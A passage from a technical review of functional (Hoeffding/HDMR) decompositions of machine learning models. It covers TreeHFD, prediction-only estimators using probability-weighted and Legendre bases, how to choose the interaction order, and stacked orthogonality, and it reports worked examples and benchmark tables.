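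An analyst who wants the interventional decomposition can use FastPD, Liu and colleagues' algorithm. It computes the marginal averages over the sample exactly, for any set of inputs, in time that grows linearly with the number of cases. Liu and colleagues compared FastPD on 96 data sets with an older method that uses the same approximation as TreeSHAP. On 33 of them, the two methods' estimates of the importance of at least one leading component differed by more than 30 percent.

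### Nine real data sets

Bénard also trained XGBoost models on nine public data sets and decomposed them into main effects and pairwise interactions. The residual in the table is the mean squared difference between the sum of TreeHFD's components and the model's predictions, as a share of the variance of those predictions. The last two columns give the largest absolute correlation between an interaction and the main effect of one of its variables, among interactions with at least 1 percent of the output variance. This correlation would be zero under exact hierarchical orthogonality. A dash means no interaction reached 1 percent.

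| Data set | Cases | Inputs | TreeHFD residual | Correlation, TreeHFD | Correlation, TreeSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abalone | 4,176 | 9 | 1% | 0.05 | 0.85 |
| Airfoil noise | 1,503 | 5 | 2% | 0.02 | 0.24 |
| Bicycle rentals | 17,389 | 8 | 3% | 0.004 | 0.13 |
| Californian housing | 20,640 | 8 | 1% | 0.05 | 0.55 |
| Concrete | 1,030 | 8 | 0.4% | 0.003 | 0.33 |
| Nutrition | 2,278 | 7 | 3% | 0.03 | 0.43 |
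| Parkinson's disease | 5,875 | 19 | 1% | 0.07 | 0.18 |
| Power plant | 9,568 | 4 | 0.1% | – | 0.9 |
| Superconductors | 21,263 | 81 | 1% | – | – |

Main effects and pairs thus reproduce 97 to 99.9 percent of the variance of these models' predictions. But a model with a small residual can still predict poorly. The nutrition model explained only 20 percent of the variance of its outcome, and its decomposition reproduces any overfitting in the model.

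In the housing data, TreeHFD's main effect of longitude has a clear peak at the San Francisco Bay Area, while TreeSHAP's has barely any peak there. TreeSHAP leaves much of the pattern in the interaction between longitude and latitude, which accounts for 16 percent of the output variance, compared with 4 percent for TreeHFD. TreeSHAP's interaction also hides the lower prices in northern and eastern California, which TreeHFD's main effects show.

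TreeSHAP's curves were noisier than TreeHFD's on all nine data sets. Bénard measured this by how much a main effect varied among each case's ten nearest neighbours in that variable. Part of the noise comes from higher-order interactions. In a model of three variables, TreeSHAP's reported main effect of x₁ is the true main effect in TreeSHAP's own decomposition minus one sixth of the three-variable term. Two cases with the same x₁ can therefore have different reported main effects. This cannot happen with TreeHFD, because each of its main effects is a function of one variable.

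Different methods can lead to the same conclusions. For the bicycle rentals, both found peaks in the morning and evening on working days and a single peak around midday at weekends. In their work on continuous inputs, Ferrere and colleagues provide an independent check using only a model's predictions. For a model of income trained on census data, their estimate of the effect of age agreed closely with TreeHFD's, particularly at ages with many cases.

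### Sparse data and a comparison with an exact method

In their 2026 paper on categorical inputs, Ferrere and colleagues object that TreeHFD is practical only for shallow trees and cannot account for sparse data, because its theory requires every combination of values to be possible. One of their examples is a data set of 67,000 positions from the game Connect Four. The board has 42 squares with three possible states each, which gives more than 10²⁰ combinations.

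The objection is correct about the theorems, but it does not rule out the calculation. TreeHFD needs data only in the grid cells of one tree at a time. Interactions are limited to pairs, and two squares have only nine combinations of states, so many of these cells can contain plenty of data even if almost all complete boards are missing. Ferrere and colleagues' exact formula for categorical inputs works with missing combinations, but they acknowledge that the decomposition is then no longer unique.

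For categorical inputs, treehfd requires one-hot encoding, which replaces a variable with one yes-or-no column per category. Two columns from the same variable can never both be 1, so one cell of their grid is always empty. By the same argument as in the AND example, their interaction is zero in every cell that contains data, which is the desired result. The analyst still has to add up the components of all of a variable's columns before interpreting its effect.

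Ferrere and colleagues compared the two methods under conditions that suit TreeHFD. The target function was a weighted sum of products, each multiplying one input from the first half of the list by one from the second. They trained XGBoost models with 100 trees of depth two on 10,000 points, using 2 to 10 inputs. Both methods reproduced the models perfectly.

| Inputs | Orthogonality error, exact formula | Orthogonality error, TreeHFD | Difference in main effects |
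|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁹ | 0.0002 | 0.0019 |
| 4 | 5.7 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 0.0047 | 0.0244 |
| 6 | 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 0.0083 | 0.0202 |
| 8 | 3.6 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 0.0086 | 0.0079 |
| 10 | 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 0.0007 | 0.0016 |

The orthogonality error is the largest average product of a component with one of its lower-order components, so it is on a different scale from the correlations in the previous table. The last column compares the average absolute size of each main effect under the two methods and combines the differences into one distance. The exact formula satisfies the constraints up to rounding error, while TreeHFD's error stays below 0.01. The close agreement supports TreeHFD's approximation for shallow trees and dense data, but the test does not cover the deep trees and sparse data that the objection concerns.

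TreeHFD also needs the split points and leaf values of every tree. Most open-source libraries provide them, but some proprietary tools return only predictions.

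## Decomposing a model that can only be queried

Some models return only predictions because their owners keep the internals secret. Others, such as neural networks, can be inspected but have no kernel weights or leaves. An analyst can still estimate the HDMR of either kind from a sample of inputs and the model's predictions for them. Ferrere and colleagues published a method for categorical inputs in 2026 and later extended it to continuous ones. Both versions use functions that already satisfy hierarchical orthogonality, so the analyst only has to estimate their coefficients.

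### Dividing by the probability

Take two inputs with finitely many values each. Choose a function s₁(x₁) whose values add up to zero, and a function s₂(x₂) with the same property. These are plain sums, without probability weights. Then divide their product by the probability p of each combination:

φ₁₂(x₁, x₂) = s₁(x₁) s₂(x₂) / p(x₁, x₂)

To check orthogonality, multiply φ₁₂ by any function h(x₁) and average. The average weights each combination by p, which cancels the divisor:

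E[φ₁₂ h] = Σ p · (s₁s₂/p) · h = (Σ s₁(x₁)h(x₁)) · (Σ s₂(x₂)) = 0

The last factor is zero by construction. The same argument works for any function of x₂. For a larger set u, the numerator has one zero-sum function per variable, and the divisor is the joint probability of the variables in u alone. Dependence between the inputs, however strong, changes only the divisor.

### The basis and its coefficients

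For a variable with N categories, Ferrere and colleagues define N − 1 functions, one for each category except the last. Each function equals 1 at its own category, −1 at the last category and 0 elsewhere. A variable with three categories has 2 such functions and a variable with four has 3. Multiplying each function of one variable by each function of the other gives 6 more. With the constant, that makes 12 functions, as many as there are combinations of categories. If every combination can occur, exactly one set of coefficients reproduces the model.

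The coefficients cₖ solve a linear system with one equation for each basis function φⱼ:

Σₖ cₖ E[φⱼφₖ] = E[f φⱼ]

These are the usual least-squares equations. The component f_u is the sum of the terms cₖφₖ that belong to the set u. When the inputs are independent, basis functions for different sets are uncorrelated, so the system splits into a separate, smaller system for each set.

The AND function with unequal weights provides a check. A binary input has only one zero-sum function, up to a multiple, so the interaction of any two binary inputs must be proportional to 1/p where they match and −1/p where they differ, with p the probability of that pair of values. Each matching pair here has probability 0.4 and each differing pair 0.1, so φ₁₂ is 2.5 for matching pairs and −10 for differing ones. Purification gave 0.1 and −0.4, which are 0.04 times these values.

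In the combination f(0,0) − f(0,1) − f(1,0) + f(1,1), the constant and the main effects cancel, which leaves c₁₂ times the sum of the four values of 1/p. That sum is 25, and the combination equals 1 for AND, so c₁₂ = 1/25 = 0.04. The interaction is proportional in size to 1/p, so it is four times as large in the rare cells as in the common ones.

*Fourier Analysis on the Boolean Hypercube via Hoeffding Functional Decomposition* gives the same basis for binary inputs, with an extra factor of 1/2 for each variable in the set. When all input combinations are equally likely, the basis functions reduce to the parity functions of computer science, which equal 1 if the number of ones is even and −1 if it is odd.

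Ferrere and colleagues consider the full system practical up to about 10,000 combinations. They tested it on two data sets that contain every combination once, so the inputs are independent. The full decomposition took 0.5 seconds for 1,728 combinations and 54 seconds for 12,960. Shapley values computed from the components were close to those from KernelSHAP, a sampling method that also needs only predictions. The mean squared difference was at most 0.044 for any input and class.

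### Choosing functions when most combinations never occur

Real tables are usually far too sparse for the full system. The Mushrooms data set describes 8,124 mushrooms with 22 categorical variables, which allow about 10¹⁴ combinations. But a function on r distinct cases is a list of r numbers, so r suitable basis functions are enough to reproduce it.

Ferrere and colleagues select them with a greedy search:

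1. List the basis functions by order, starting with the constant, then those of one variable, then those of two.
2. Evaluate the next function on the observed cases.
3. Keep it if no weighted sum of the functions already kept gives the same values, and discard it otherwise.
4. Stop after r functions, or earlier at a chosen budget.
5. Solve the linear system for the functions kept.

Their first test had five inputs, with x₃ always equal to x₂ and x₅ constant. The other three were independent and uniform on 0, 1 and 2, and the model was the sign of x₁ − x₂ + 0.5x₃. The search kept no function of x₃ or x₅. It gave x₁ a variance of 0.518, x₂ a variance of 0.074 and their interaction another 0.074, which agrees with direct averaging over the nine combinations of x₁ and x₂. If x₃ came before x₂ in the list, the search would assign the same effect to x₃ instead of x₂.

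### Why the decomposition stops being unique

An example of Ferrere and colleagues has two binary inputs that are never both 1. Two one-hot columns of the same variable have this support of three points. Let the probabilities be 1/2 for (0, 0) and 1/4 for each of the other two:

| x₁, x₂ | Probability | φ₁ | φ₂ | φ₁₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 1/2 | 4/3 | 4/3 | 2 |
| 0, 1 | 1/4 | 4/3 | −4 | −4 |
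| 1, 0 | 1/4 | −4 | 4/3 | −4 |

With the constant there are four functions but only three points, so one function is redundant. Now decompose the model f = x₁. Without φ₁₂, the result is 1/4 − (3/16)φ₁, a main effect of x₁ alone. Without φ₁, it is

1/12 + (3/16)φ₂ − (1/6)φ₁₂

This has a main effect of x₂ and an interaction, but no main effect of x₁. The two expressions agree at all three points. Ferrere and colleagues prefer the first because it is simpler. The greedy search tries main effects before interactions, so it finds the first expression.

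Hierarchical orthogonality rules out the second expression. The values of φ₁₂ sum to 1 − 1 − 1 = −1, so their average is not zero. The cancellation in the proof requires all four cells, and one is missing. The paper states that its functions are hierarchically orthogonal on any support, but the proof factorises the sum as if no cell were empty. The correct interaction on these three points is zero, and the HDMR is unique.

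The greedy search discards φ₁₂ here, but it can keep a faulty function in a larger table. In Connect Four, a square cannot hold a piece if the square below it is empty. The table for a square and the one below it has nine cells, two of them impossible, and some of its basis functions do not average to zero. An analyst can fix this by regressing each affected function on the functions of smaller subsets of its variables and keeping the residual. The existence result for categorical inputs therefore still holds, even though the formula does not always produce the decomposition.

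Uniqueness fails when the inputs are identical, or when there are more valid functions than cases. In the survey of 10,000 people with 20 yes-or-no questions, any five questions have only 32 combinations of answers. A survey of this size will usually contain them all, so the basis functions for up to five questions are valid. There are 21,700 of these functions, but at most 10,000 can be independent on the sample, so many decompositions satisfy every constraint.

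Sparse support also affects models that learn interactions during training. In *When Are Neural Interaction Discoveries Real?*, Kuskova, Zaytsev and Coppedge (2026) study neural time-series models in which one variable can scale another's effect. They prove that when the inputs occupy only a low-dimensional region, models with different interaction structures can make the same predictions on all the observed data but different predictions elsewhere.

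Kuskova and colleagues propose two checks. The first is the effective rank of the inputs' covariance matrix, which measures roughly how many independent directions the inputs vary in. The second is to train the model twice from different random seeds and compare the interactions. The inputs varied widely in both air-quality data from Beijing and development indicators, but the interactions were stable across seeds only for the air-quality data.

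The first check can miss nonlinear dependence. If x₁ is symmetric around zero and x₂ = x₁², their covariance is zero even though x₁ determines x₂. For a fixed, query-only model, the counterpart of the second check is to reorder the inputs, repeat the greedy search and see which components change.

### Results for categorical inputs

Ferrere and colleagues measured success by the reconstruction R², the share of the variance of the model's predictions that the retained components reproduce. With main effects alone, the results ranged from perfect to useless:

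| Data set | Model | Distinct cases | Functions kept | Reconstruction R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mushrooms | boosted trees | 8,124 | 86 | about 1 |
| Binarised MNIST | neural network | 60,000 | 674 | 0.54 |
| Connect Four | random forest | 67,000 | 83 | 0.45 |
| Dota 2 | neural network | 102,000 | 112 | 0.36 |
| Poker Hand | transformer | 25,000 | 76 | 0.003 |

The Mushrooms calculation took 0.3 seconds and ranked odour among the most important variables, as expected for these data. The main effects reproduce the model on the 8,124 observed mushrooms but do not determine its predictions for other combinations of feature values, where the model's variables may well interact.

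Poker Hand is the opposite case. The model classifies hands of five cards, each described by rank and suit. The class depends on how the cards match, so a single card gives almost no information about the class. The transformer classified 98 percent of hands correctly, so the R² of 0.003 reflects the structure of the problem rather than a poor model.

With 5,000 functions, the method assigned ranks about ten times as much importance as suits. This is plausible, since suits matter only for flushes, which are rare. Attention rollout, which traces attention weights through a transformer's layers, divided importance much more evenly between the two.

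For MNIST, the researchers converted images of handwritten digits to black and white pixels and decomposed the network's predicted probability that the digit is a 3. They dropped pixels that never change and considered interactions only between nearby pixels.

| Functions | Time | Reconstruction R² |
|---|---|---|
| 674 (main effects) | 10 seconds | 0.54 |
| 2,500 | 90 seconds | 0.77 |
| 5,000 | 5 minutes | 0.83 |
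| 10,000 | 15 minutes | 0.86 |

The last 5,000 functions raised R² by only 0.03, and part of that gain is probably chance, because R² comes from the same 60,000 images used to fit the coefficients. Even 5,000 random functions would fit about one eleventh of the remaining variance, which would raise R² by 0.015.

The greedy search is also the main bottleneck, because it compares each new function with all those already kept. *Fourier Analysis on the Boolean Hypercube via Hoeffding Functional Decomposition* avoids this search by fitting all functions up to a chosen order at once with an elastic net, which penalizes both the absolute values and the squares of the coefficients. The penalty makes the solution unique, but the choice between equivalent solutions then depends on the penalty rather than the data. The elastic net can also give weight to functions like φ₁₂ in the example above, which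 the greedy search would discard.

The elastic net reproduced 93 percent of the variance for models of one protein data set with 13 binary inputs. On GB1, a set of 149,361 protein variants, main effects and pairwise interactions reproduced only 66 percent of the variance for both boosted trees and a neural network. The computation took about two minutes.

### Legendre polynomials for continuous inputs

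For continuous inputs, integrals replace sums and a density replaces the probability. Ferrere and colleagues scale each input to lie between −1 and 1 and use Legendre polynomials, a standard family that starts with x and (3x² − 1)/2. All of them except the constant integrate to zero over this range. For a set u, the basis functions are

φ_u(x_u) = (product of one Legendre polynomial per variable in u) / p_u(x_u)

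where p_u is the joint density of those variables.

The cancellation is easy to see in one of the test distributions, where two inputs have density (1 + ρ̃x₁x₂)/4 and correlation ρ = ρ̃/3, with ρ̃ constant. The simplest interaction function is 4x₁x₂/(1 + ρ̃x₁x₂). Multiplying it by the density gives x₁x₂, which integrates to zero over x₂ for every x₁. The plain product x₁x₂ does not satisfy this condition, because its average at fixed x₁ is ρx₁².

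A continuous function generally needs infinitely many basis functions, so the proof has to show that the expansion converges. Ferrere and colleagues prove that their functions form a Riesz basis when the density in the box stays between two positive constants. Every function with finite variance then has exactly one set of coefficients, and its expansion converges in any order, so grouping the terms by the variables they involve gives the components.

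A Riesz basis is also stable. The sum of squared coefficients lies between two fixed multiples of the function's mean square, so a small change in the model cannot cause an arbitrarily large change in its components. But the multiples depend on the density and may be far apart if some combinations of inputs are very rare.

### The estimator

The theorem assumes that the analyst knows the densities and uses infinitely many functions. The estimator of Ferrere and colleagues replaces both with finite approximations:

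1. Standardise each input and apply the hyperbolic tangent, which maps it to a value between −1 and 1.
2. Estimate the density of each variable and each pair as a short sum of Legendre polynomials, whose coefficients are averages over the sample.
3. Replace density estimates below a small threshold, usually 0.01, to avoid dividing by values near zero.
4. Build the basis functions up to a chosen order and polynomial degree.
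5. Select a subset of them with a stepwise regression method and fit the model's predictions by least squares.

With eight inputs, pairwise interactions and polynomials up to degree ten, step 4 produces 2,881 functions. The transformation in step 1 does not change the HDMR, because it is invertible and acts on one variable at a time. However, it does not guarantee that the density condition holds. For Gaussian inputs, the transformed density still falls to zero at the edges. In a simulation with Gaussian inputs, the estimated main effects still followed the exact ones closely, but the researchers had built the target from the same polynomials as the estimator.

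Errors in the estimated density weaken orthogonality because the ratio of the true density to the estimated one remains in the average. Ferrere and colleagues argue that capturing the density's overall trend is enough, but the two densities cancel exactly only if the estimate is exact. Main effects are less sensitive to these errors because subtracting the mean satisfies their constraint.

### Tests on six data sets

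Ferrere and colleagues applied the estimator to boosted trees, neural networks, explainable boosting machines and neural additive models, which use one small network per input. The table gives the reconstruction R². The number in brackets is the order limit, 1 for main effects only and 2 for main effects and pairs. A dash means they did not train the model.

| Data set | Boosted trees | Neural network | Explainable boosting | Neural additive |
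|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycle rentals | 0.92 (2) | 0.91 (2) | 0.96 (2) | – |
| Californian housing | 0.86 (2) | 0.88 (1) | 0.89 (2) | 0.94 (1) |
| Census income | 0.91 (1) | 0.94 (1) | 0.90 (1) | – |
| Electrical grid | 0.89 (2) | 0.95 (2) | 0.99 (2) | 1.00 (1) |
| Diabetes | 0.85 (2) | 0.99 (2) | 0.97 (2) | 1.00 (1) |
| Superconductors | 0.86 (1) | 0.89 (1) | 0.88 (1) | – |

The additive models show how much of the shortfall comes from the estimator. A neural additive model has no interactions, so its main effects should reproduce it exactly, but the R² on the housing data is 0.94. The explainable boosting machine for the same data has only main effects and pairs, yet its R² is only 0.89. Low-degree polynomials cannot follow every bend and step in the fitted curves. The missing part in these two models therefore belongs to the main effects and pairs, although the researchers regard the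 last few percent as noise that an explanation can leave out.

The largest correlation between an interaction and one of its main effects was 0.096, by the same measure as in the TreeHFD tests. When the order limit is 1, the constraint holds automatically, but the fitted main effects may differ from the HDMR main effects, as in any fit that omits interactions.

The method was fast, taking at most 11 seconds per decomposition and less than one second for the census models, which had 48,842 cases. Its ranking of the inputs agreed well with those of Shapley methods, with average rank correlations between 0.91 and 0.93. The lowest single correlation was 0.76, for boosted trees on the bicycle data, where day of the week had 1.5 percent of the importance by main effects and 9.9 percent by TreeSHAP. The two scores probably differ because the day matters mainly through its interaction with the hour,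 which the main-effect score leaves out.

Ferrere and colleagues call the estimator a proof of concept and prove nothing about its error. They do not show how the error depends on the sample size, the polynomial degree, the order limit or the quality of the density estimates, or how to choose these settings so that the estimated components approach the true ones. They leave the convergence rate open even when the density is known, because the standard theory assumes an orthogonal basis. A high reconstruction R² does not show that each component is correct, because it measures only the fit of their sum.

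### When to use this method

This method suits models whose internals are unavailable or that, like neural networks, have no formula the other methods can use. It lets an analyst compare different types of model with the same procedure. It needs predictions only for observed cases, so unlike partial dependence it never relies on the model's output for impossible combinations. When there are only a few categorical inputs and every combination is present, it is exact and there is little reason to use anything else.

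When an analyst has the trees of an ensemble, purification or TreeHFD is usually the better choice, because tables, unlike polynomials, can represent the steps of a tree exactly. An analyst can also split a polynomial kernel machine directly, because it has a finite list of features. For a Gaussian kernel, the choice depends on whether the inputs are independent. The closed form is exact if they are, while a method based on predictions can account for dependence.

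Two other methods can decompose a model from its predictions. The corrected basis of Chastaing and colleagues needs no density estimates, but its corrections are only as good as its single-variable functions. Lengerich and colleagues suggest approximating the model with trees and purifying the trees. The components then describe the approximation, so the analyst must first check how closely it matches the original model on new cases.

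## Deciding how many orders of interaction to keep

Most of the methods described so far need an order limit T, the largest number of variables allowed in a retained component. A low limit keeps the components few enough to compute and plot. If the limit is too low, the retained components do not reproduce the model, and with dependent inputs they can also assign effects to the wrong variables.

### How the number of components grows

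With d inputs, there are 1 + d + d(d − 1)/2 components of up to two variables. Eight inputs give 1 + 8 + 28 = 37, and the 81 inputs of the superconductor data give 1 + 81 + 3,240 = 3,322. Adding three-variable components raises the total for the superconductor data to 88,642.

Each component also needs several coefficients. Ferrere and colleagues note that, with M basis functions per variable, a component of k variables has M^k products of basis functions, each with its own coefficient. For M = 10 and 81 inputs, the constant and main effects take 811 coefficients. Adding pairs raises the total to 324,811, about 15 times the number of cases in the superconductor data, for which Ferrere and colleagues kept only main effects.

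Computing time grows faster than the number of coefficients. *midr* (Asashiba, Kozuma and Iwasawa, 2025) presents an R package that fits main effects and pairwise interactions to a model's predictions. In a test with 10,000 cases, going from 8 to 16 inputs raised the number of coefficients from 900 to 3,400 and the time from 5 to 50 seconds. A faster solver reduced the 50 seconds to 18, but it cannot detect when the solution is not unique.

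### Why low orders often suffice, and when they do not

Bastian and Rabitz write that components of at most three variables are enough in most applications. They expect this mainly when the inputs are meaningful quantities for the output, as in physical systems. Ferrere and colleagues cite two principles from statistics. The sparsity-of-effects principle is the observation that main effects and low-order interactions usually drive most of a response. The reluctance principle is a rule for preferring a lower-order effect whenever it explains the data about as well as a higher-order one. Neither principle guarantees that low-order components are enough for a particular trained model.

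Bastian and Rabitz also mention a theorem by Kolmogorov, which shows that every continuous function on a cube can be built from one-variable functions and addition. The theorem does not imply that low-order components suffice, because some of those functions take sums involving all the inputs. For example, x₁x₂ can be written as ½[(x₁ + x₂)² − x₁² − x₂²], which uses only squares, sums and a constant factor, but x₁x₂ can still be a pure interaction.

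Evidence from trained models mostly supports stopping at pairs. Main effects and pairs reproduced most of the variance in most of the real-data tests described earlier, though main effects alone failed almost completely for poker hands. Ferrere and colleagues caution that their results do not exclude higher-order effects, and *Unifying local and global model explanations by functional decomposition* (2023) reports higher-order interactions in its experiments.

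Thresholds are a common source of higher orders. Suppose three independent inputs each equal 1 or −1 with probability 1/2, and the model returns the sign of their sum. This majority vote can be written as

f = (x₁ + x₂ + x₃)/2 − x₁x₂x₃/2

The main effects account for 3/4 of the variance and the three-variable interaction for 1/4, while all the pair components are zero. The threshold creates the interaction, since the sum has none.

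In *Mean dimension of radial basis functions*, Hoyt and Owen (2023) cite their earlier result for functions of a weighted sum of d independent Gaussian inputs. The average order of such a function's components can grow in proportion to √d if the function has jumps, but stays bounded however many inputs there are if its slope is bounded.

### The product of n independent inputs

Products also produce high orders, and Bastian and Rabitz give an exact formula for them. Let f = x₁x₂⋯xₙ, where the inputs are independent with the same mean μ and standard deviation σ. Their coefficient of variation is κ = σ/μ. As with product kernels, splitting each factor into its average and the rest, here μ and xᵢ − μ, and multiplying out gives the HDMR components:

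f_u(x_u) = μ^(n − |u|) · ∏ (xᵢ − μ), with the product over the variables in u

A component of k variables has variance

μ^(2(n − k)) · σ^(2k) = μ^(2n) · κ^(2k)

There are C(n, k) such components, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k variables from n. By the binomial theorem, the variances of all the components add up to μ^(2n)((1 + κ²)^n − 1). Dividing by this total gives

share of order k = C(n, k) κ^(2k) / ((1 + κ²)^n − 1)

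For two inputs uniform between 0 and 1, κ² is 1/3 and the main effects have a share of (2/3)/(7/9) = 6/7, which agrees with the first product example. With ten inputs, the formula gives these shares:

| κ | Order 1 | Order 2 | Order 3 | Order 4 and above | Average order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 0.750 | 0.211 | 0.035 | 0.004 | 1.29 |
| 1/2 | 0.301 | 0.338 | 0.226 | 0.135 | 2.24 |
| 1 | 0.010 | 0.044 | 0.117 | 0.829 | 5.00 |

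For a product of ten independent inputs, each with a standard deviation κ times its mean, main effects and two-way interactions together account for 96 percent of the variance at κ = 1/4, 64 percent at κ = 1/2 and 5 percent at κ = 1. Whether two orders are enough for the same function therefore depends on the distribution of its inputs. If the inputs have mean zero, all the variance lies in the ten-way interaction.

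A small κ alone does not justify a low order limit when there are many inputs, because their small variations multiply. With κ = 1/4 and 100 inputs, orders one and two together account for only 6 percent of the variance.

### The 2018 experiment on this product

Bastian and Rabitz trained boosted ensembles on the product of ten inputs, drawn from beta distributions between 0 and 1 with the three values of κ in the table. Each run used 10,000 points, split into training and test data, and each ensemble had 5,000 trees of depth six. They standardised the data, so always predicting the mean would give a squared error of about 1. They repeated the experiment 50 times.

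| κ | Mean test error | Standard deviation over runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| 1/2 | 0.39 | 0.12 |
| 1 | 10.1 | 45.6 |

The first two rows fit the expectation that a function is harder to learn when more of its variance lies in high orders. The third row is hard to interpret because at κ = 1 the product is almost always close to zero and very occasionally much larger. Its kurtosis is about 276,000, compared with 3 for a Gaussian variable. A few extreme cases can therefore dominate both the standardisation and the test error, which would explain why the standard deviation is more than four times the mean.

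The depth limit explains little of this error. Trees of depth six cannot represent interactions among seven or more variables, but at κ = 1 those interactions account for only 17 percent of the variance.

The experiment also changed the shape of the input distribution along with κ, so it does not isolate the effect of interaction order. It measured how well the ensembles predict the product, but testing an order limit requires comparing an ensemble's predictions with the sum of its own low-order components.

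### Estimating the average order

The last column of the table of shares is the mean dimension, the average number of variables in a component, weighted by variance. For independent inputs, an analyst can estimate it without computing any components. Hoyt and Owen (2020), in *Efficient estimation of the ANOVA mean dimension*, use predictions for pairs of cases that differ in a single input:

1. Draw a case from the input distribution and record the prediction.
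2. Replace one input with a new random draw and record the prediction again.
3. Average half the squared difference over many such pairs. This estimates the total variance of all components that contain the input.
4. Repeat for every input, add up the results and divide by the variance of f.

This sum counts a component of k variables k times, once for each variable, so it equals the average order. In the ten-input product with κ = 1/2, the components containing any one input account for 22.4 percent of the variance, so the sum over all ten inputs is 2.24.

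If the mean dimension is 1 + ε, interactions account for at most a share ε of the variance. Components of more than T variables account for at most ε/T, because the order of each exceeds 1 by at least T. For the product with κ = 1/4, this bounds the share of components of more than two variables at 0.29/2, or 15 percent, while their true share is 4 percent.

Hoyt and Owen applied the method to a neural network that classified 98.5 percent of handwritten digits correctly from 784 pixels. The network computes a score for each digit, and a final step called softmax converts the scores into probabilities. Across 13 ways of drawing random pixels, the mean dimension of the scores was between 1.35 and 1.92. For the probabilities, it was between 2.8 and 36 when the pixel values came from real images. Softmax exponentiates the scores, which turns sums into products, so decomposing the scores will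 usually take fewer orders than decomposing the probabilities.

A mean dimension of 1.92 still allows up to 46 percent of the variance to come from interactions among three or more variables. The method draws each pixel independently, which produces images unlike real digits. For the probability of the digit 1, two estimates of the mean dimension were 936 and 4,109, which is impossible because the mean dimension can't exceed the number of pixels, 784. This probability hardly varied when the pixels were pure noise, so the last step of the estimate divided by a tiny variance.

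For kernel machines, the choice of kernel can favour low orders. Hoyt and Owen (2023) prove that multiquadric kernels, which are powers of a constant plus the squared distance, become nearly additive as the number of independent inputs grows. Gaussian kernels, by contrast, can have any mean dimension between 1 and the number of inputs. A machine with a nearly additive kernel could still represent strong interactions, but only through large weights of opposite sign that cancel the additive parts, and this cancellation is numerically fragile.

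### Low-order components and the best low-order fit

When the inputs are independent, the best additive fit is the constant plus the HDMR main effects, because each omitted interaction is uncorrelated with every function of a single variable. When the inputs are dependent, the best additive fit can differ from this sum, as in the earlier example x₁x₂ + x₃².

A small example shows how much this can matter. Let x₁ and x₂ be independent and equal to 1 or −1 with probability 1/2 each. Let x₃ equal x₁x₂ with probability 3/4 and −x₁x₂ otherwise. The model is

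f = x₁x₂

The product x₁x₂ averages to zero at each value of x₁ and at each value of x₂, so it is a pure interaction. Every main effect in the HDMR is zero, and f₁₂ = x₁x₂. All eight combinations of values are possible, so this decomposition is unique.

Now fit the best additive function a₀ + a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + a₃x₃. For inputs with two values, this form covers every additive function. The three inputs have mean zero and are uncorrelated with one another, so each coefficient is the average of f times the input. For x₁ and x₂ this average is zero. For x₃ it is

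E[x₁x₂x₃] = 3/4 − 1/4 = 1/2

The best additive fit is therefore 0.5x₃, which explains 0.25 of the variance of f. The HDMR main effects explain none.

The additive fit is correct as an approximation, since x₃ helps to predict x₁x₂, but the model does not use x₃. If x₃ were a protected attribute, an auditor who read the fit as a description of the model could wrongly conclude that the model uses it. Adding pairwise terms removes the error, because the x₁x₂ term then fits f exactly and the coefficient of x₃ falls to zero.

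Any method that fits only low orders can make this mistake, because the terms it keeps absorb part of what it omits. Asashiba and colleagues use Maximum Interpretation Decomposition, which chooses the best approximation up to a given order, sets the intermediate orders to zero and assigns the remainder to the component that involves all the variables. Its retained terms satisfy the same averaging constraints as HDMR components. In the example, 0.5x₃ has mean zero, as a main effect must, so checking the constraints would not reveal the problem. Checking the correlations between pairs of inputs would not help either, because they are all zero.

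### Stacked orthogonality

*Achieving interpretable machine learning by functional decomposition of black-box models* (Köhler, Rügamer and Schmid, 2024) defines the components so as to give the best low-order fit. Its rule, called stacked orthogonality, requires the sum of all components of one order to be uncorrelated with everything that lower orders can express, including functions of other variables. The main effects then capture as much of the model as any additive function can.

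The printed condition is weaker. It only requires the sum of the order-k components to be uncorrelated with the sum of the lower-order components. For f = x₁ + x₁x₂ with independent inputs of ±1, this would also allow the main effects x₁/2 and x₂/2, with the rest in the interaction. The algorithm enforces the full rule:

1. Sample inputs and record the model's predictions for them.
2. Fit a neural additive model, which has one small network for each set of variables, until it reproduces the predictions almost perfectly.
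3. Starting at the highest order, find the part of the components that the lower-order networks can express.
4. Subtract that part from the components and add it to the lower orders.
5. Repeat one order down, until only main effects and the constant remain below.

In the three-variable example, the main effects become 0.5x₃ and the pairwise interactions together become x₁x₂ − 0.5x₃. The algorithm subtracts the lower-order part from each interaction, so the component listed for x₁ and x₂ now changes with x₃. Under hierarchical orthogonality, by contrast, a component depends only on its own variables.

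The main advantage is that the variance splits exactly by order, even when the inputs are dependent. In the example, the shares are 0.25 for order one and 0.75 for order two. In a talk with the same title, Schmid (2026) calls the combined share of main effects and pairs the "degree of interpretability". For a random forest that predicts the biological condition of streams around Chesapeake Bay, main effects alone had a share of 0.908, so an additive function can reproduce about 91 percent of the variance of its predictions.

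Köhler and colleagues tested the algorithm on functions of ten correlated inputs with known main effects, three pair components and a ten-variable interaction. The estimated main effects followed the true curves well but smoothed out some sharp bends. The estimated shares were less stable. In one of three scenarios, the estimated share of interactions beyond pairs fell from 8 percent with 2,000 points to 2 percent with 5,000.

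Fitting a separate network for every set of variables is practical only with few inputs. With more inputs, analysts can choose which effects to see individually and fit the rest with one network that takes all the variables.

Stacked orthogonality is suited to replacing a model or measuring how close it is to additive. HDMR is better for finding which variables the model combines, if the calculation includes enough orders.

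### A stopping procedure

An analyst can choose the order limit by fitting several limits and comparing them:

1. Divide a sample of inputs into a fitting part and a held-out part, and obtain the model's predictions for both.
2. Fit all components of up to T variables together, for T = 1, 2 and 3.
3. For each T, compute the reconstruction R² on the held-out part.
4. For each component, compute its mean squared change from one limit to the next, divided by the variance of the predictions.
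5. Choose the smallest T with a high enough R² whose components hardly change at T + 1.

In the example f = x₁x₂, R² is 0.25 at T = 1 and 1 at T = 2. The main effect of x₃ goes from 0.5x₃ to zero, a change of 0.25 on the scale of step 4. Nothing changes at T = 3, so T = 2 is enough.

Both checks are necessary. For the product of ten independent inputs with κ = 1/2, the components are the same at every limit, but R² is 0.30, 0.64 and 0.86 when the limit is one, two and three orders. Conversely, a high R² does not rule out a small effect that belongs to another variable.

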